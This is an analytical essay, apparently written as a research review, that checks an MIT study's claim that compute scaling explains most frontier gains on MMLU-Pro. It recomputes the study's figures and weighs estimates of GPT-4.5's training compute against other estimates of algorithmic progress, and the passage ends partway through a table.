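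### The 77% and 88% figures

Scaling accounts for about 115% of the rise in performance from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5. The study's most widely repeated figure, 80–90%, seems to come from rounding scaling's share of each model's *level* of performance, which is 77% for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5.

These level shares fit a count of compute that starts from about 10^18 FLOP, where the predicted score is only about 0.1%. Mertens and colleagues also report that the importance of scaling fell by 26.6% for the smallest models that can reach a 15% score. Counting from 10^18 FLOP gives a similar fall, from about 76% to 50%, so they probably used this starting point or one close to it.

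The chart of these shares can also mislead. Mertens and colleagues calculated the shares in log-odds, then colored the same fraction of each model's score bar. Scaling therefore fills 88% of GPT-4.5's bar, or about 74 of its 84.6 points. But those 74 points are not what GPT-4.5 would lose if its compute shrank, because log-odds don't convert to percentage points at a fixed rate. Mertens and colleagues say in the caption that they colored the bars this way to make the chart easier to read.

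When a factor's share of the level rises from 77% to 88%, that factor must have contributed more than 77% of the increase, as long as both models are measured from the same starting point, wherever that is. The two percentages are therefore consistent with the frontier result, but neither measures it.

### Smaller models with the same score

Mertens and colleagues also asked how much compute a developer needs to reach a modest score of 15% on the rescaled test. Among the ten large developers, the comparison runs from Google's Flan-UL2, which scored 16.6% with 10^23.1 FLOP, to Nvidia's Minitron 4B, which scored 18.0% with 10^21.4 FLOP, about 50 times less.

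The smaller budget subtracts 1.4 from the log-odds. Shared progress adds 0.7, the developer effect of moving from Google to Nvidia adds 0.8, and the model effect is close to zero, so the total change is +0.1. With a fiftieth of the compute and none of the improvements, Flan-UL2 would have scored about 5%. Better methods made up the whole difference, with shared progress and the developer effect contributing about equally.

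Shared progress adds the same 0.7 in both the frontier and small-model comparisons, because the equation gives every model in a period the same bonus whatever its size. The contrast between the two results therefore isn't evidence that better methods helped small models more than large ones. It comes mainly from compute, which rose 5,000-fold at the frontier but fell 50-fold in the small-model comparison, so the same gain from methods looks minor in the first case and decisive in the second.

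The 50-fold figure may also overstate how much the compute needed for this performance fell. Searching for the smallest model that passes a threshold tends to turn up models with unusually low compute estimates, some of which are too low. Nvidia made Minitron 4B, for example, by shrinking a larger model and retraining it. Minitron's estimate of 10^21.4 FLOP is only enough to train 4 billion parameters on about 100 billion tokens, so it probably leaves out the training of the larger model. A developer without a larger model to start from could not have matched Minitron with that much compute.

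When Mertens and colleagues included small developers, the fall in required compute grew to nearly 8,000-fold. They give no details of that calculation. The same caution applies even more strongly here, because many small developers fine-tune models that others trained.

### Checks on the curve and the time periods

The log-odds conversion assumes a symmetric S-curve, in which scores level off near 100% the same way they rise from zero. GPT-4.5 is on the upper part of the curve, so a different shape there could change how much compute its score seems to require. To test this, Mertens and colleagues made the curve asymmetric by replacing the score y in the odds with y^v. They chose v = 0.7 and v = 1.2 themselves because the data weren't rich enough to estimate v together with the other parameters. They describe the results as very similar. The charts for these versions repeat the level shares,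 but there is no new table of contributions to the frontier gain, so the effect on the +2.9 figure is unknown.

The three periods are also long. A developer that released most of its models late in a period would benefit from several months of extra progress, and the regression would count that as the developer's own efficiency. Mertens and colleagues therefore tried separate effects for each quarter, although some quarters had too few models, and a smooth trend in months with a squared term. The developer effects stayed similar, and the shares of variance hardly moved. This is good evidence that a secret sauce exists, but weaker support for the frontier result, because the reported checks don't recalculate the path from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5.

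A third check let the compute coefficient differ between periods. The coefficient was higher in the two later periods, but the increases were smaller than their standard errors, so the data are compatible with either a constant or a rising coefficient.

### The same analysis on hard mathematics

The study's replication on a second benchmark is more informative than these checks. Mertens and colleagues had scores for 785 models on MATH Level 5, the hardest tier in a collection of competition mathematics problems. These scores are less comparable than those for MMLU-Pro because the leaderboard gave each model four worked examples before the question, while the 43 models the team added from Epoch AI's data had none.

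Methods play a larger part in mathematics than on MMLU-Pro. Shared progress is equivalent to using 11 times as much compute, compared with 7.5 times on MMLU-Pro, and developer effects contribute somewhat more to the gains. Models at the 90th percentile of efficiency are 186 times as efficient as those at the 10th, compared with 41 times on MMLU-Pro. Mertens and colleagues suggest that some developers deliberately worked on mathematics, which would produce larger gains and a wider spread.

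Mertens and colleagues call the MATH Level 5 results qualitatively similar to those on MMLU-Pro because compute is still the largest contributor to the level of frontier performance. But compute's share of that level fell from 75% for the first frontier model to 73% for the last, whereas on MMLU-Pro it rose. If a factor's share falls from 75% to 73% as the total grows, that factor must have supplied less than 73% of the growth. For example, if the total grew from 4 units to 6, scaling's contribution would have grown from 3 units to 4.38, which is 69% of the gain. If the researchers measured both models from the same starting point, as they seem to have done for MMLU-Pro, then scaling alone did not cover the frontier gain on MATH Level 5.

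A separate analysis points to a similar difference between the two benchmarks. Zhang, Jin, Syrgkanis and Kakade (2026) estimated the accuracy that only the top 2% of models exceed at each level of compute. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities — reproduction*, a web page that lists and tests their claims, they found that this boundary stayed stable over time on MMLU-Pro but rose on MATH Level 5. Stability would be expected if the best developers could raise their MMLU-Pro scores only by using more compute. In mathematics, developers also found ways to score higher with the same compute.

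## When would scaling alone reproduce the full gain?

Scaling alone covers a gain if the compute term is at least as large as the whole rise in log-odds:

β × log10(new compute / old compute) ≥ rise in log-odds

As before, β is the compute coefficient. The smallest increase in compute that meets the condition is 10^(rise / β).

Between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, the log-odds rose by 2.54. Mertens and colleagues estimate that each tenfold increase in compute raises the log-odds by 0.789 (β), so scaling alone would reproduce the full gain if compute grew by a factor of at least 10^3.22, or about 1,660. Llama 2 70B used about 10^23.9 FLOP, which puts the threshold for GPT-4.5 at about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. The study's figure for GPT-4.5 is 10^27.6 FLOP, or about 4 × 10^27, which is three times the threshold.

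The four contributions sum to the total rise, so compute alone is sufficient exactly when the other three sum to zero or less. In the published split, shared progress and the developer effect add 1.0 and the model effect subtracts 1.3. Compute's contribution therefore exceeds the total rise, but only by 0.38 in log-odds before rounding. This surplus disappears if the study overstates GPT-4.5's compute by a factor of three, or if β is 15% too high.

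The benchmark scores are much more certain than the compute estimates or the slope. If GPT-4.5's score were two points higher, scaling's share of the gain would fall only from 115% to 108%. The table changes compute and slope one at a time, then replaces GPT-4.5, which scored 84.6%, with DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model that scored 73.2%. The shares are calculated from published coefficients, scores and compute estimates, and none of the sources reports them in this form. The break-even β is the slope at which scaling would account for exactly 100% of the gain.

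| Last model and assumption | Compute growth | β | Break-even β | Share of gain from scaling | Score from scaling alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, the study's own figures | 5,000× | 0.79 | 0.69 | 115% | 89% |
| GPT-4.5, compute inferred from scores | 81× | 0.79 | 1.33 | 59% | 66% |
| GPT-4.5, compute from hardware, low end | 157× | 0.79 | 1.16 | 68% | 71% |
| GPT-4.5, compute from hardware, high end | 718× | 0.79 | 0.89 | 89% | 80% |
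| GPT-4.5, bottom of β's 95% interval | 5,000× | 0.41 | 0.69 | 60% | 67% |
| GPT-4.5, top of β's 95% interval | 5,000× | 1.17 | 0.69 | 170% | 97% |
| GPT-4.5, β for the first release period | 5,000× | 0.64 | 0.69 | 93% | 82% |
| GPT-4.5, β for major developers' larger models | 5,000× | 0.47 | 0.69 | 68% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V3, all parameters | 79× | 0.79 | 0.97 | 81% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-V3, only the parameters each token uses | 4× | 0.79 | 2.99 | 26% | 41% |

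### Estimates of GPT-4.5's compute

OpenAI has not disclosed how much compute it used to train GPT-4.5, so every figure is an outside estimate. Each tenfold change in the estimate shifts the share of the gain attributed to scaling by 31 percentage points.

The study's compute figure for GPT-4.5, 10^27.6 FLOP, comes from LifeArchitect.ai. In June 2026 the site's *Models Table* listed the model at 4.5 trillion parameters. If Mertens and colleagues used a similar size, that much compute implies about 147 trillion training tokens, roughly ten times what DeepSeek used for V3.

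Alan Thompson (2026), who compiles the table and is not the Neil Thompson of the MIT study, says he bases such numbers on a model's price, its benchmark scores, the hardware its developer could have used, comparisons with open models, and tips from inside the laboratories. The method has had successes. For example, he listed Grok-3 at 3 trillion parameters months before xAI's chief executive gave the same figure. But he also warns that a listed 2 trillion means about 1 to 3 trillion. He starts each token estimate from the parameter estimate and a ratio of tokens to parameters, then refines it against other evidence, so an error in size can enter the compute formula twice. If the size estimate is double the true figure and the token estimate has doubled with it, the compute estimate is four times too high, which is more than the surplus allows.

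Thompson also treats a jump in benchmark scores between generations, including on MMLU-Pro, as a sign that the developer built a bigger model and spent more compute. If a jump on MMLU-Pro raised his compute estimate for GPT-4.5, then the finding that compute explains the jump is partly circular.

The lowest estimate in the table has the same problem more directly. Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 and labels the figure low-precision. When developers reveal too little, Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-curve relating score to compute for models with known compute, then finds the compute at which the curve reaches the unknown model's score. It takes the median of these results across benchmarks. When Epoch AI tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor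 of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.

That is a reasonable way to guess whether a model crossed a regulatory threshold, but it can't show how much of a score compute explains. If a model used an enormous amount of compute and got a mediocre score, the method would return only the modest amount that a model on the fitted curve needs for that score, and the inefficiency would not show up in the data. Yet GPT-4.5's inefficiency is part of what the study's model effect of −1.3 measures. Epoch AI also fitted its curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family, which lowers the inferred compute further. The 59% in the table therefore mostly reflects the distance between Epoch AI's curves and the MIT regression line, and is weak evidence about GPT-4.5 itself.

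Training compute can also be estimated from hardware, without using the scores. For a breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 spending, Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5's training run used between 40,000 and 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for between 90 and 165 days (10th and 90th percentiles). The evidence includes satellite images of a Microsoft data center in Arizona, and Epoch AI considers it better than the evidence on the FLOP count. Converting chips and days into FLOP also requires a chip's peak speed and the fraction of that speed achieved in training. A LessWrong discussion, *OpenAI releases GPT-4.5*, assumes 40% utilization and calculates that 32,000 H100s produce about 10^26 FLOP in three months, which implies a peak of about 10^15 operations per second for each chip.

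With those values, the low ends of both ranges give

40,000 chips × 90 days × 86,400 seconds × 0.4 × 10^15 ≈ 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

and the high ends give 5.7 × 10^26. Scaling's share is then between 68% and 89%. The range pairs low with low and high with high, so it is fairly cautious, but the truth could still be above it. H100s run 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as the 16-bit arithmetic assumed here. If OpenAI had trained entirely in 8-bit at the same utilization, the high end would double and scaling's share would reach 98%.

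Other entries in Epoch AI's list of large models also suggest that GPT-4.5's compute was in this region rather than at 6.4 × 10^25. A comment on Claude Opus 4 groups GPT-4.5 with Grok-3 in the next generation of models by compute, and Epoch AI estimates Grok-3's compute at 4.6 × 10^26 from evidence about its hardware and training time. If GPT-4.5 used the same compute, scaling would account for 86% of the gain.

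The study's figure of 4 × 10^27 FLOP looks implausible when converted into chips and dollars. At 40% utilization, 100,000 H100s would take more than three years to perform that much computation. The run would use about 2.8 billion chip-hours and cost about $5.5 billion at $2 an hour, Epoch AI's figure for the general industry price. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on all its research and training compute in 2024. A note in Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the cost of training xAI's Grok 4 at around $500 million and GPT-4.5's slightly below that. At $2 a chip-hour, $500 million pays for about 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

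Even the break-even amount of compute seems infeasible for a model that OpenAI probably trained between May and September 2024. Using that much would have cost about $1.8 billion and occupied 100,000 chips for over a year. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an Epoch AI researcher estimates that a run of 10^27 FLOP, slightly below break-even, would take at least 200,000 GPUs, twice the high estimate for GPT-4.5's cluster, and probably more.

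The hardware estimate deserves the most weight because it doesn't depend on GPT-4.5's score. By that estimate, scaling alone falls short of the full gain, though not by much at the high end.

### The slope of the line

If the study is right about GPT-4.5 and compute grew 5,000-fold, scaling alone reproduces the full gain when β is at least 0.69. That threshold is only about half a standard error below the estimate of 0.789, and across the 95% interval scaling accounts for between 60% and 170% of the gain. So even if every compute figure is correct, the regression is too imprecise to show whether scaling alone was enough or fell well short.

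It isn't obvious which slope to use, either. The counterfactual scales up a model from the first release period with the methods of its time, so the natural choice would be that period's slope. When Mertens and colleagues let β differ between periods, the first period's slope was 0.642, which gives scaling 93% of the gain, just short of the full amount. This estimate is even less precise than the main one, with a standard error of 0.25, and the differences between periods could be noise.

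GPT-4.5 is also a very large model, so the slope among large models matters. Mertens and colleagues split the major developers' 122 models at the median compute and found a slope (β) of 1.10 in the smaller half and 0.467 in the larger half. If the two estimates are independent, the difference is more than twice its standard error. So the relationship between compute and log-odds may flatten at large scale, although the main regression treats it as a straight line.

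With a slope of 0.467, a 5,000-fold increase in compute takes Llama 2 70B to 71% instead of 89%. Reaching GPT-4.5's score would take about a 280,000-fold increase. Better methods also appear equivalent to much more compute. Shared progress is only slightly larger among these models than in the full sample (0.80 versus 0.69 in log-odds), but it is equivalent to 51 times the compute instead of 7.5 times. With this slope and the hardware estimates of GPT-4.5's compute, scaling would account for only 40–52% of the gain.

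The larger half contains just 61 models from ten developers, and standard errors calculated from so few groups tend to be too small. It includes all the OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI models, and the compute figures for many of those are guesses. Errors in compute tend to flatten a fitted line, so the true slope among large models could be steeper than 0.467. But even the top of the slope's 95% interval, 0.69, barely reaches break-even.

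### Ending with DeepSeek-V3

Mertens and colleagues knew that the LifeArchitect.ai figures are unreliable. In an appendix, they repeat the analysis without those figures, which leaves 793 of the 809 models. This excludes GPT-4.5, so the frontier comparison runs from Llama 2 70B to DeepSeek-V3, whose developer published its size and token count.

The appendix table splits this gain into +1.5 for scaling, +0.7 for shared progress, −0.3 for the developer and −0.7 for the model effect, and gives a total of +2.5. But the four parts sum to +1.2, and the two scores, 30.2% and 73.2%, imply a rise of 1.84. The GPT-4.5 table also gives a total of +2.5, so the figure may be left over from there.

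DeepSeek reports 75.9% on MMLU-Pro in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which becomes 73.2% after rescaling for guesses, so the score is right and the rise should be 1.84. The scaling term is also right, given the study's compute figures, because 10^23.9 to 10^25.8 is 1.9 orders of magnitude and 1.9 × 0.789 is 1.5. The developer term matches the difference between the published effects for DeepSeek and Meta. The remaining term, the model effect, would have to be about −0.1 rather than −0.7 for the parts to sum to 1.84.

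Scaling therefore contributes 1.5 of 1.84, or about 81%. By itself, it would take Llama 2 70B to 66%, seven points below DeepSeek-V3. Mertens and colleagues write that scaling remains the dominant source of frontier growth in this version, and the 81% share supports this. But the stronger claim, that scaling alone can account for the entire increase, does not hold without the LifeArchitect.ai figures.

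### Total and active parameters

The 81% depends on how DeepSeek-V3's parameters are counted. In an ordinary ("dense") model, every token passes through all the parameters. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. *Assembly of Experts* (2025) explains that such a model divides some of its layers into many blocks, called experts, and a small trained router sends each token to only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3 also has shared experts that process every token. It has 671 billion parameters in total, but each token uses only 37 billion, about one eighteenth.

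The compute formula counts about six operations per parameter for each token, but an expert that a token skips performs none. The right number for a mixture-of-experts model is therefore the active parameters, those that each token uses. With DeepSeek's 14.8 trillion training tokens, the two ways of counting give

all parameters: 6 × 671 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, or 10^25.8

active parameters: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 10^24.5

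The study's compute figure for DeepSeek-V3, 10^25.8, matches a calculation that counts all of the model's parameters. If only the active parameters are counted, DeepSeek-V3 used only about four times as much compute as Llama 2 70B. Scaling then contributes 0.49 of the 1.84 rise, about a quarter, and would by itself have lifted the score from 30% to 41%.

Inactive parameters can let a mixture-of-experts model store more than a dense model that performs the same number of operations, which improves its score. Counting all the parameters as compute credits this gain to compute, but a decomposition that separates compute from methods should credit it to methods, because it comes from a better design.

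The same mistake would make developers of these models look inefficient. Counting all of DeepSeek-V3's parameters inflates its compute 18-fold, which lowers its apparent efficiency by about 1.0 in log-odds. DeepSeek has the lowest developer effect of the ten companies in the study, 0.28, even though the industry regarded it at the time as unusually good at saving compute. The counting method probably explains part of that odd result, but the effect is an average over several DeepSeek models, and the method may not affect them all equally.

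For GPT-4, a closed model, LifeArchitect.ai's page *GPT-4* lists 1.76 trillion parameters and 16 trillion training tokens, from which the formula gives 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate, based on the hardware and the length of the run, is 2.1 × 10^25, about an eighth of that. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5*, an essay in an AI newsletter, describes GPT-4 as a mixture of experts with over a trillion parameters, of which about 200 billion are active. With 200 billion parameters instead of 1.76 trillion, the formula gives 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, within about 10% of Epoch AI's figure.

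GPT-4.5 may well be a similar case. The *Models Table* counts total parameters for mixture-of-experts models, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many of GPT-4.5's parameters are active. If the proportion were the same as in GPT-4, the study's estimate would fall from 4 × 10^27 to about 4.5 × 10^26, well inside the range from the hardware evidence. This is speculative, but it would explain most of the gap between the two estimates even if LifeArchitect.ai is roughly right about the model's size.

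### Starting from GPT-4

The comparison also starts from a model that was behind the frontier. Llama 2 70B, released in July 2023, was the best-scoring model in the study's data for that period, but OpenAI had released GPT-4, a better model, four months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used about 26 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B. Part of the measured growth in frontier compute is therefore the difference between Meta's and OpenAI's compute in 2023.

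The hardware estimates imply that compute grew between 6-fold and 27-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. The LifeArchitect.ai figures for total parameters, if used for both models, imply growth of about 24-fold (4 × 10^27 divided by 1.7 × 10^26). By either estimate, compute at the frontier grew far less than 5,000-fold.

This doesn't by itself lower scaling's share, because GPT-4 presumably also scored higher than Llama 2 70B, which would leave a smaller gain to explain. The study gives no MMLU-Pro score for GPT-4, so the share is unknown, but we can use the break-even condition to calculate the score GPT-4 would have needed for scaling alone to reach GPT-4.5's level. With β at 0.789, a 27-fold increase in compute adds 1.13 to the log-odds, so GPT-4 would have needed a rescaled score of about 64%. With a 6-fold increase, it would have needed about 75%. These rescaled scores correspond to answering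 68% to 77% of questions correctly, compared with 37% for Llama 2 70B.

GPT-4.5 is also an unusual endpoint. Epoch AI notes in its essay on GPT-5 that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best-performing models used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Compute for the models that used the most grew about fivefold a year, but those models often weren't the best. A threefold increase adds only 0.38 to the log-odds, enough to move a score from 50% to 59%. A researcher who tracked the best models only through 2024, before GPT-4.5, would see much less compute growth.

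### Refitting the slope

Most of these tests correct the compute of one model and leave β alone, which isn't entirely fair, because the regression estimates β from the same compute figures. If the data overstate the compute of the biggest models, the fitted line is too flat and β is too small. In the extreme case, if the data overstate every compute gap between models, measured in orders of magnitude, by the same factor, correcting the data would increase β by that factor and leave scaling's contribution unchanged.

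The real corrections are less uniform. GPT-4.5 is one model in 809, so changing its compute alone would barely move the line. Removing all the LifeArchitect.ai figures also seems to have made little difference, since a scaling contribution of 1.5 over 1.9 orders of magnitude still implies a β of about 0.8. Recalculating compute for every mixture-of-experts model from its active parameters could have a larger effect, depending on how many of these models the sample contains and where they lie.

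With the hardware estimates for GPT-4.5, a refitted β would have to be between 0.89 and 1.16 for scaling to account for the whole gain. That is possible, because the study's regression on all the major developers' models gives 0.885, almost exactly the lower figure. With active parameters for DeepSeek-V3, β would have to be about 3, meaning that a tenfold increase in compute would take a model from 50% to 95%. The slopes in the study's regressions are all less than half that steep.

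## How do other decompositions divide credit among compute, data and algorithms?

The MIT comparison of Llama 2 70B with GPT-4.5 depends heavily on a guess about one model's compute. Other researchers have fitted trends to many models at once, so their results depend less on any single guess. Most credit better methods with a substantial part of the gains, though they disagree widely about how much. Some also treat training data as a separate input, so they credit data with part of what Mertens and colleagues would count as compute.

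### Image classification

The approach comes from work on image classifiers, programs that identify the object in a photograph. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu used a dataset of 124 classifiers tested on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs.

Erdil and Besiroglu's equation multiplies a compute curve by a data curve. On the compute curve, each extra year has an effect of 0.159 and each unit of ln(compute) has an effect of 0.154, so a year of better methods is equivalent to 0.159 / 0.154 = 1.03 units of ln(compute). That is the same as multiplying compute by e^1.03, or about 2.8. When they repeated the fit on resampled data, they got a slightly slower rate, with the compute needed for a given accuracy halving every nine months, or falling 2.5-fold a year. The 95% interval runs from 4 to 25 months, which is 8-fold down to 1.4-fold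 a year. On the data curve, the yearly effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

They then compared pairs of well-known classifiers, using Shapley values to divide credit for the improvement among compute, algorithms and data. From AlexNet to BiT-L, the error rate fell by 24.2 percentage points. Compute gets 47.2% of the credit, or 11.4 points. Algorithms get 40.8%, or 9.9 points, and data gets 12.1%, or 2.9 points. So compute was the largest factor in this pair, but it accounts for less than half of the improvement.

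Other pairs give quite different splits. ResNet50 had no more training images than AlexNet, so data gets no credit in that comparison, while algorithms get 65%. From ResNet50 to the much larger ViT-e, algorithms get 34%, compute 41% and data 25%. Erdil and Besiroglu summarize all the pairs as 25–70% for algorithms, 30–55% for compute and 10–30% for data. These ranges show the variation between pairs but don't include the considerable uncertainty in the fitted coefficients.

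### Language models and the 8.4-month halving time

Ho and colleagues applied the same idea to 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023. They measured performance by loss on WikiText and Penn Treebank, two long-established collections of English text. Their equation, with its penalties for finite parameters (N) and finite training tokens (D), is easier to read if the gains from better methods appear as growth in the inputs:

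loss = A / N_eff^α + B / D_eff^β

N_eff = N × e^(g × years)

D_eff = D × e^(h × years)

A method that gets the same result from half the text in effect doubles the developer's data. Training compute is proportional to parameters times data (N × D), so if better methods increase effective N and D at yearly rates g and h, they multiply effective compute by e^(g + h) each year. The published estimates give g = 0.004 / 0.068 = 0.06 and h = 0.036 / 0.040 = 0.90. The sum is 0.96, so the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2 / 0.96 = 0.72 years, or 8.7 months. Ho and colleagues report a median of 8.4 months from resampled fits, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Halving every 8.4 months is a 2.7-fold gain each year, which later writers usually round to 3.

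The total gain from better methods is better determined than its split between data and parameters. Neither yearly coefficient is distinguishable from zero, but when one is high the other is low, and their sum stays positive. The Epoch AI essay on software progress reports that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes moved most of the gain from data to parameters. The finding that methods mainly save data rather than parameters therefore deserves little weight.

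Even the total is less certain than the first interval suggests. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the equation, and the ten that predicted best gave a median of 7.8 months with an interval of 1.5 to 17.6. The conference version of their paper widens the 90% interval to about 2 to 22 months, or 64-fold to 1.5-fold a year. According to the Epoch AI essay, another researcher later found a bug in the code, though it didn't change the numbers much.

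Ho and colleagues again used Shapley values to divide credit for the fall in perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) from one specific model to another. Three of their comparisons show how much the split varies. RNNs and LSTMs are older network designs that read text one word at a time, and the transformer replaced them.

| Comparison | More parameters | More data | Better use of parameters | Better use of data |
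|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 12.7% | 46.5% | 4.9% | 35.9% |
| RNN (2012) to GPT-3 | 48.6% | 32.4% | 2.1% | 16.8% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-3 | 56.8% | 35.9% | 0.8% | 6.4% |

In the last row, scaling gets 92.7% of the credit (56.8% + 35.9%) and efficiency gains get about 7%. Across all their comparisons, Ho and colleagues attribute 60–95% of the gains to scaling and 5–40% to algorithms.

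The 7% is small despite a halving time of 8.4 months, for two reasons. First, the two models are only two or three years apart, which at that rate gives a gain of 7-fold to 20-fold, while GPT-3 has hundreds of times as many parameters as its predecessor and was trained on far more text. Second, nearly all the estimated efficiency gain falls on the text side, where doubling the text shrinks the second penalty by only 2.7%, compared with the 4.6% by which doubling the parameters shrinks the first.

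Both models in that row are transformers, so the comparison leaves out the gain from switching to that design. Ho and colleagues separately estimate that the switch was equivalent to using 7.2 times the compute (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7), or to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A comparison that starts just after a major invention can therefore credit almost all of the improvement to scaling.

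### Data as part of compute, and data as a separate input

In the GPT-3 row, compute gets 92.7% of the credit if growth in data is counted as part of compute, and 56.8% if it is counted separately. Mertens and colleagues use a single compute term, which includes all growth in the amount of text because the compute formula includes the number of tokens. Ho and colleagues estimate the two effects separately but add them together when they say that scaling dominates.

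Image classifiers differ because developers often train them on the same photographs many times, so they can raise compute without collecting more images. They can also train on more distinct images with fewer passes, which leaves compute about the same. In the AlexNet to BiT-L comparison, data's 12.1% is therefore the credit for a larger collection of images with compute held fixed, and it is in addition to compute's 47.2%. It isn't directly comparable to the 35.9% for text in the GPT-3 row, which is one of the two parts of compute.

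Recent growth rates suggest that data now accounts for a large part of the growth in language models' training compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about 5-fold a year and training datasets about 2.5-fold. If both trends described the same models, and each model trained on its data once, the remaining growth would come from parameters doubling every year. More text would then supply ln 2.5 / ln 5 = 57% of the growth in compute. Adding better methods at the 2.7-fold rate splits the growth in effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude, into roughly 27% for parameters, 35% for text and 38% for methods. This split is only a rough estimate, because the two trends may come from different sets of models.

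All of these studies count the benefit of better data, as opposed to more data, under methods. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their equation can't separate better text from better use of text. Their methods term also includes the gains from moving to models that read longer passages at once. They roughly estimate that the resulting reduction in loss was 10–60% as large as the reduction from algorithmic progress.

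The Epoch AI essay suggests that most of what researchers call algorithmic progress may come from better data, including text that other models wrote. Its example is DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT, which kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of the training compute, excluding the compute used to train BERT. If the essay is right, crediting these gains to data would leave new algorithms with a much smaller share than the usual figures suggest.

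### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

WikiText loss is a poor guide to whether a model can write software or answer a science question, and most benchmarks that test such skills last only a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, researchers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind got around this by combining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They gave each model one capability rating and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and fitted

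score = S(slope × (capability − difficulty))

where S is the logistic S-curve. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. Benchmarks that share some models tie the scale together, so it can compare an old model with a new one that never took the same test. GPT-4 has a rating of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

To separate compute from methods, the team assumed that

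capability = k × ln(compute) + b

where b is the quality of a model's methods. They estimated k within three families of Meta models, Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, because the models in a family differ mainly in compute. The average was 0.168. They could then calculate b for any model with a known compute figure. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year.

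Three model families are a small sample. The Llama and Llama 2 slopes imply gains from methods of 5-fold and 4-fold a year, but the flatter Llama 3.1 slope implies 20-fold, and the team couldn't explain the difference. The full range is 1-fold to 50-fold. The slopes may also understate the benefit of compute. Meta trained every size of Llama 2 on the same 2 trillion tokens, so compute within that family grows only through parameters. A developer who increases parameters and text together probably gets more from each tenfold increase in compute, which would make the true gain from methods smaller than 6-fold.

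The overall frontier rating rose by about 0.55 a year. Methods at fixed compute would supply about 0.30 of that, leaving 0.25, or 46%, for compute. With k at 0.168, a yearly gain of 0.25 requires compute to grow about 4.5-fold a year, close to the measured trend of 5-fold. But the team puts the contribution of methods anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 a year, so compute's share could be as high as 82% or as low as 9%.

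These ratings include GPT-4, so they also allow a fairer version of the MIT comparison, between two OpenAI models. Capability rose by 0.49 from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, which compute alone would explain if it had grown by a factor of e^(0.49 / 0.168), or about 18. The hardware evidence implies that compute grew 6-fold to 27-fold, which alone would explain 61% to 113% of the gain. The MIT conclusion could therefore be right for this pair. Compute scaling can't explain the further rise of 0.56 from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, because Epoch AI believes that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5.

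### The cost of matching an existing model

MIRI estimated a much faster rate of progress by measuring how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. It used models from 2023 to 2025 and measured their capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each threshold on the index (5, 10, 15 and so on), MIRI took the models that reached it with less compute than any before them and fit a line through them. The line's slope is the rate of progress at that threshold.

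The median slope is 16-fold a year. A weighted average, with more weight on thresholds that have more data, gives 57-fold, which MIRI rounds to 60. Individual thresholds vary enormously:

| Index threshold | Yearly fall in required compute |
|---|---|
| 20 | 9-fold |
| 25 | 210-fold |
| 40 | 17-fold |
| 45 | 30,000-fold |
| 50 | 2-fold |

No line has more than eight models on it, and some have only two. The line for a threshold of 45 starts with xAI's Grok-3, followed a week later by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which used far less compute by estimate. The field's methods almost certainly did not improve tenfold in that week. xAI had used a great deal of compute to reach that level, and the method counts that inefficiency as later progress by everyone else.

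A commenter on the post argued that the results depended on two compute-heavy models, Grok-3 and Llama 3.1 405B. Recalculating without them gave a weighted average of 44-fold and left the median at 16-fold, and the commenter withdrew the claim. Other objections are harder to answer. Newer models have had more opportunity to train on test-like questions, and many use extra compute when they answer, which the training figure omits. MIRI's own check on a pair of Alibaba's Qwen models illustrates the problem of omitted compute. The newer model beat one released seven and a half months earlier with a tenth of the training compute, a rate of about 40-fold a year, but it generates so many more tokens per answer that it costs more to run.

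MIRI's overall estimate, which also draws on other studies, is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold. The commenter still thought the method was unreliable but predicted a 13-fold fall over the following year at one of the higher thresholds. So MIRI and the commenter disagreed more about the evidence than about the likely rate.

As MIRI points out, none of this is an estimate of progress at the frontier, where developers have no stronger model to learn from.

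### What each rate implies for compute's share

If compute grows 5-fold a year and methods improve r-fold, compute's share of the growth in effective compute is

ln 5 / (ln 5 + ln r)

The table applies this to each estimate and also includes a rate based on prices. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that algorithmic progress cuts the price of running open models 3.2-fold a year at a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions. That figure already excludes savings from cheaper hardware.

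| Estimate | Yearly gain from methods | Compute's share | Share across the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
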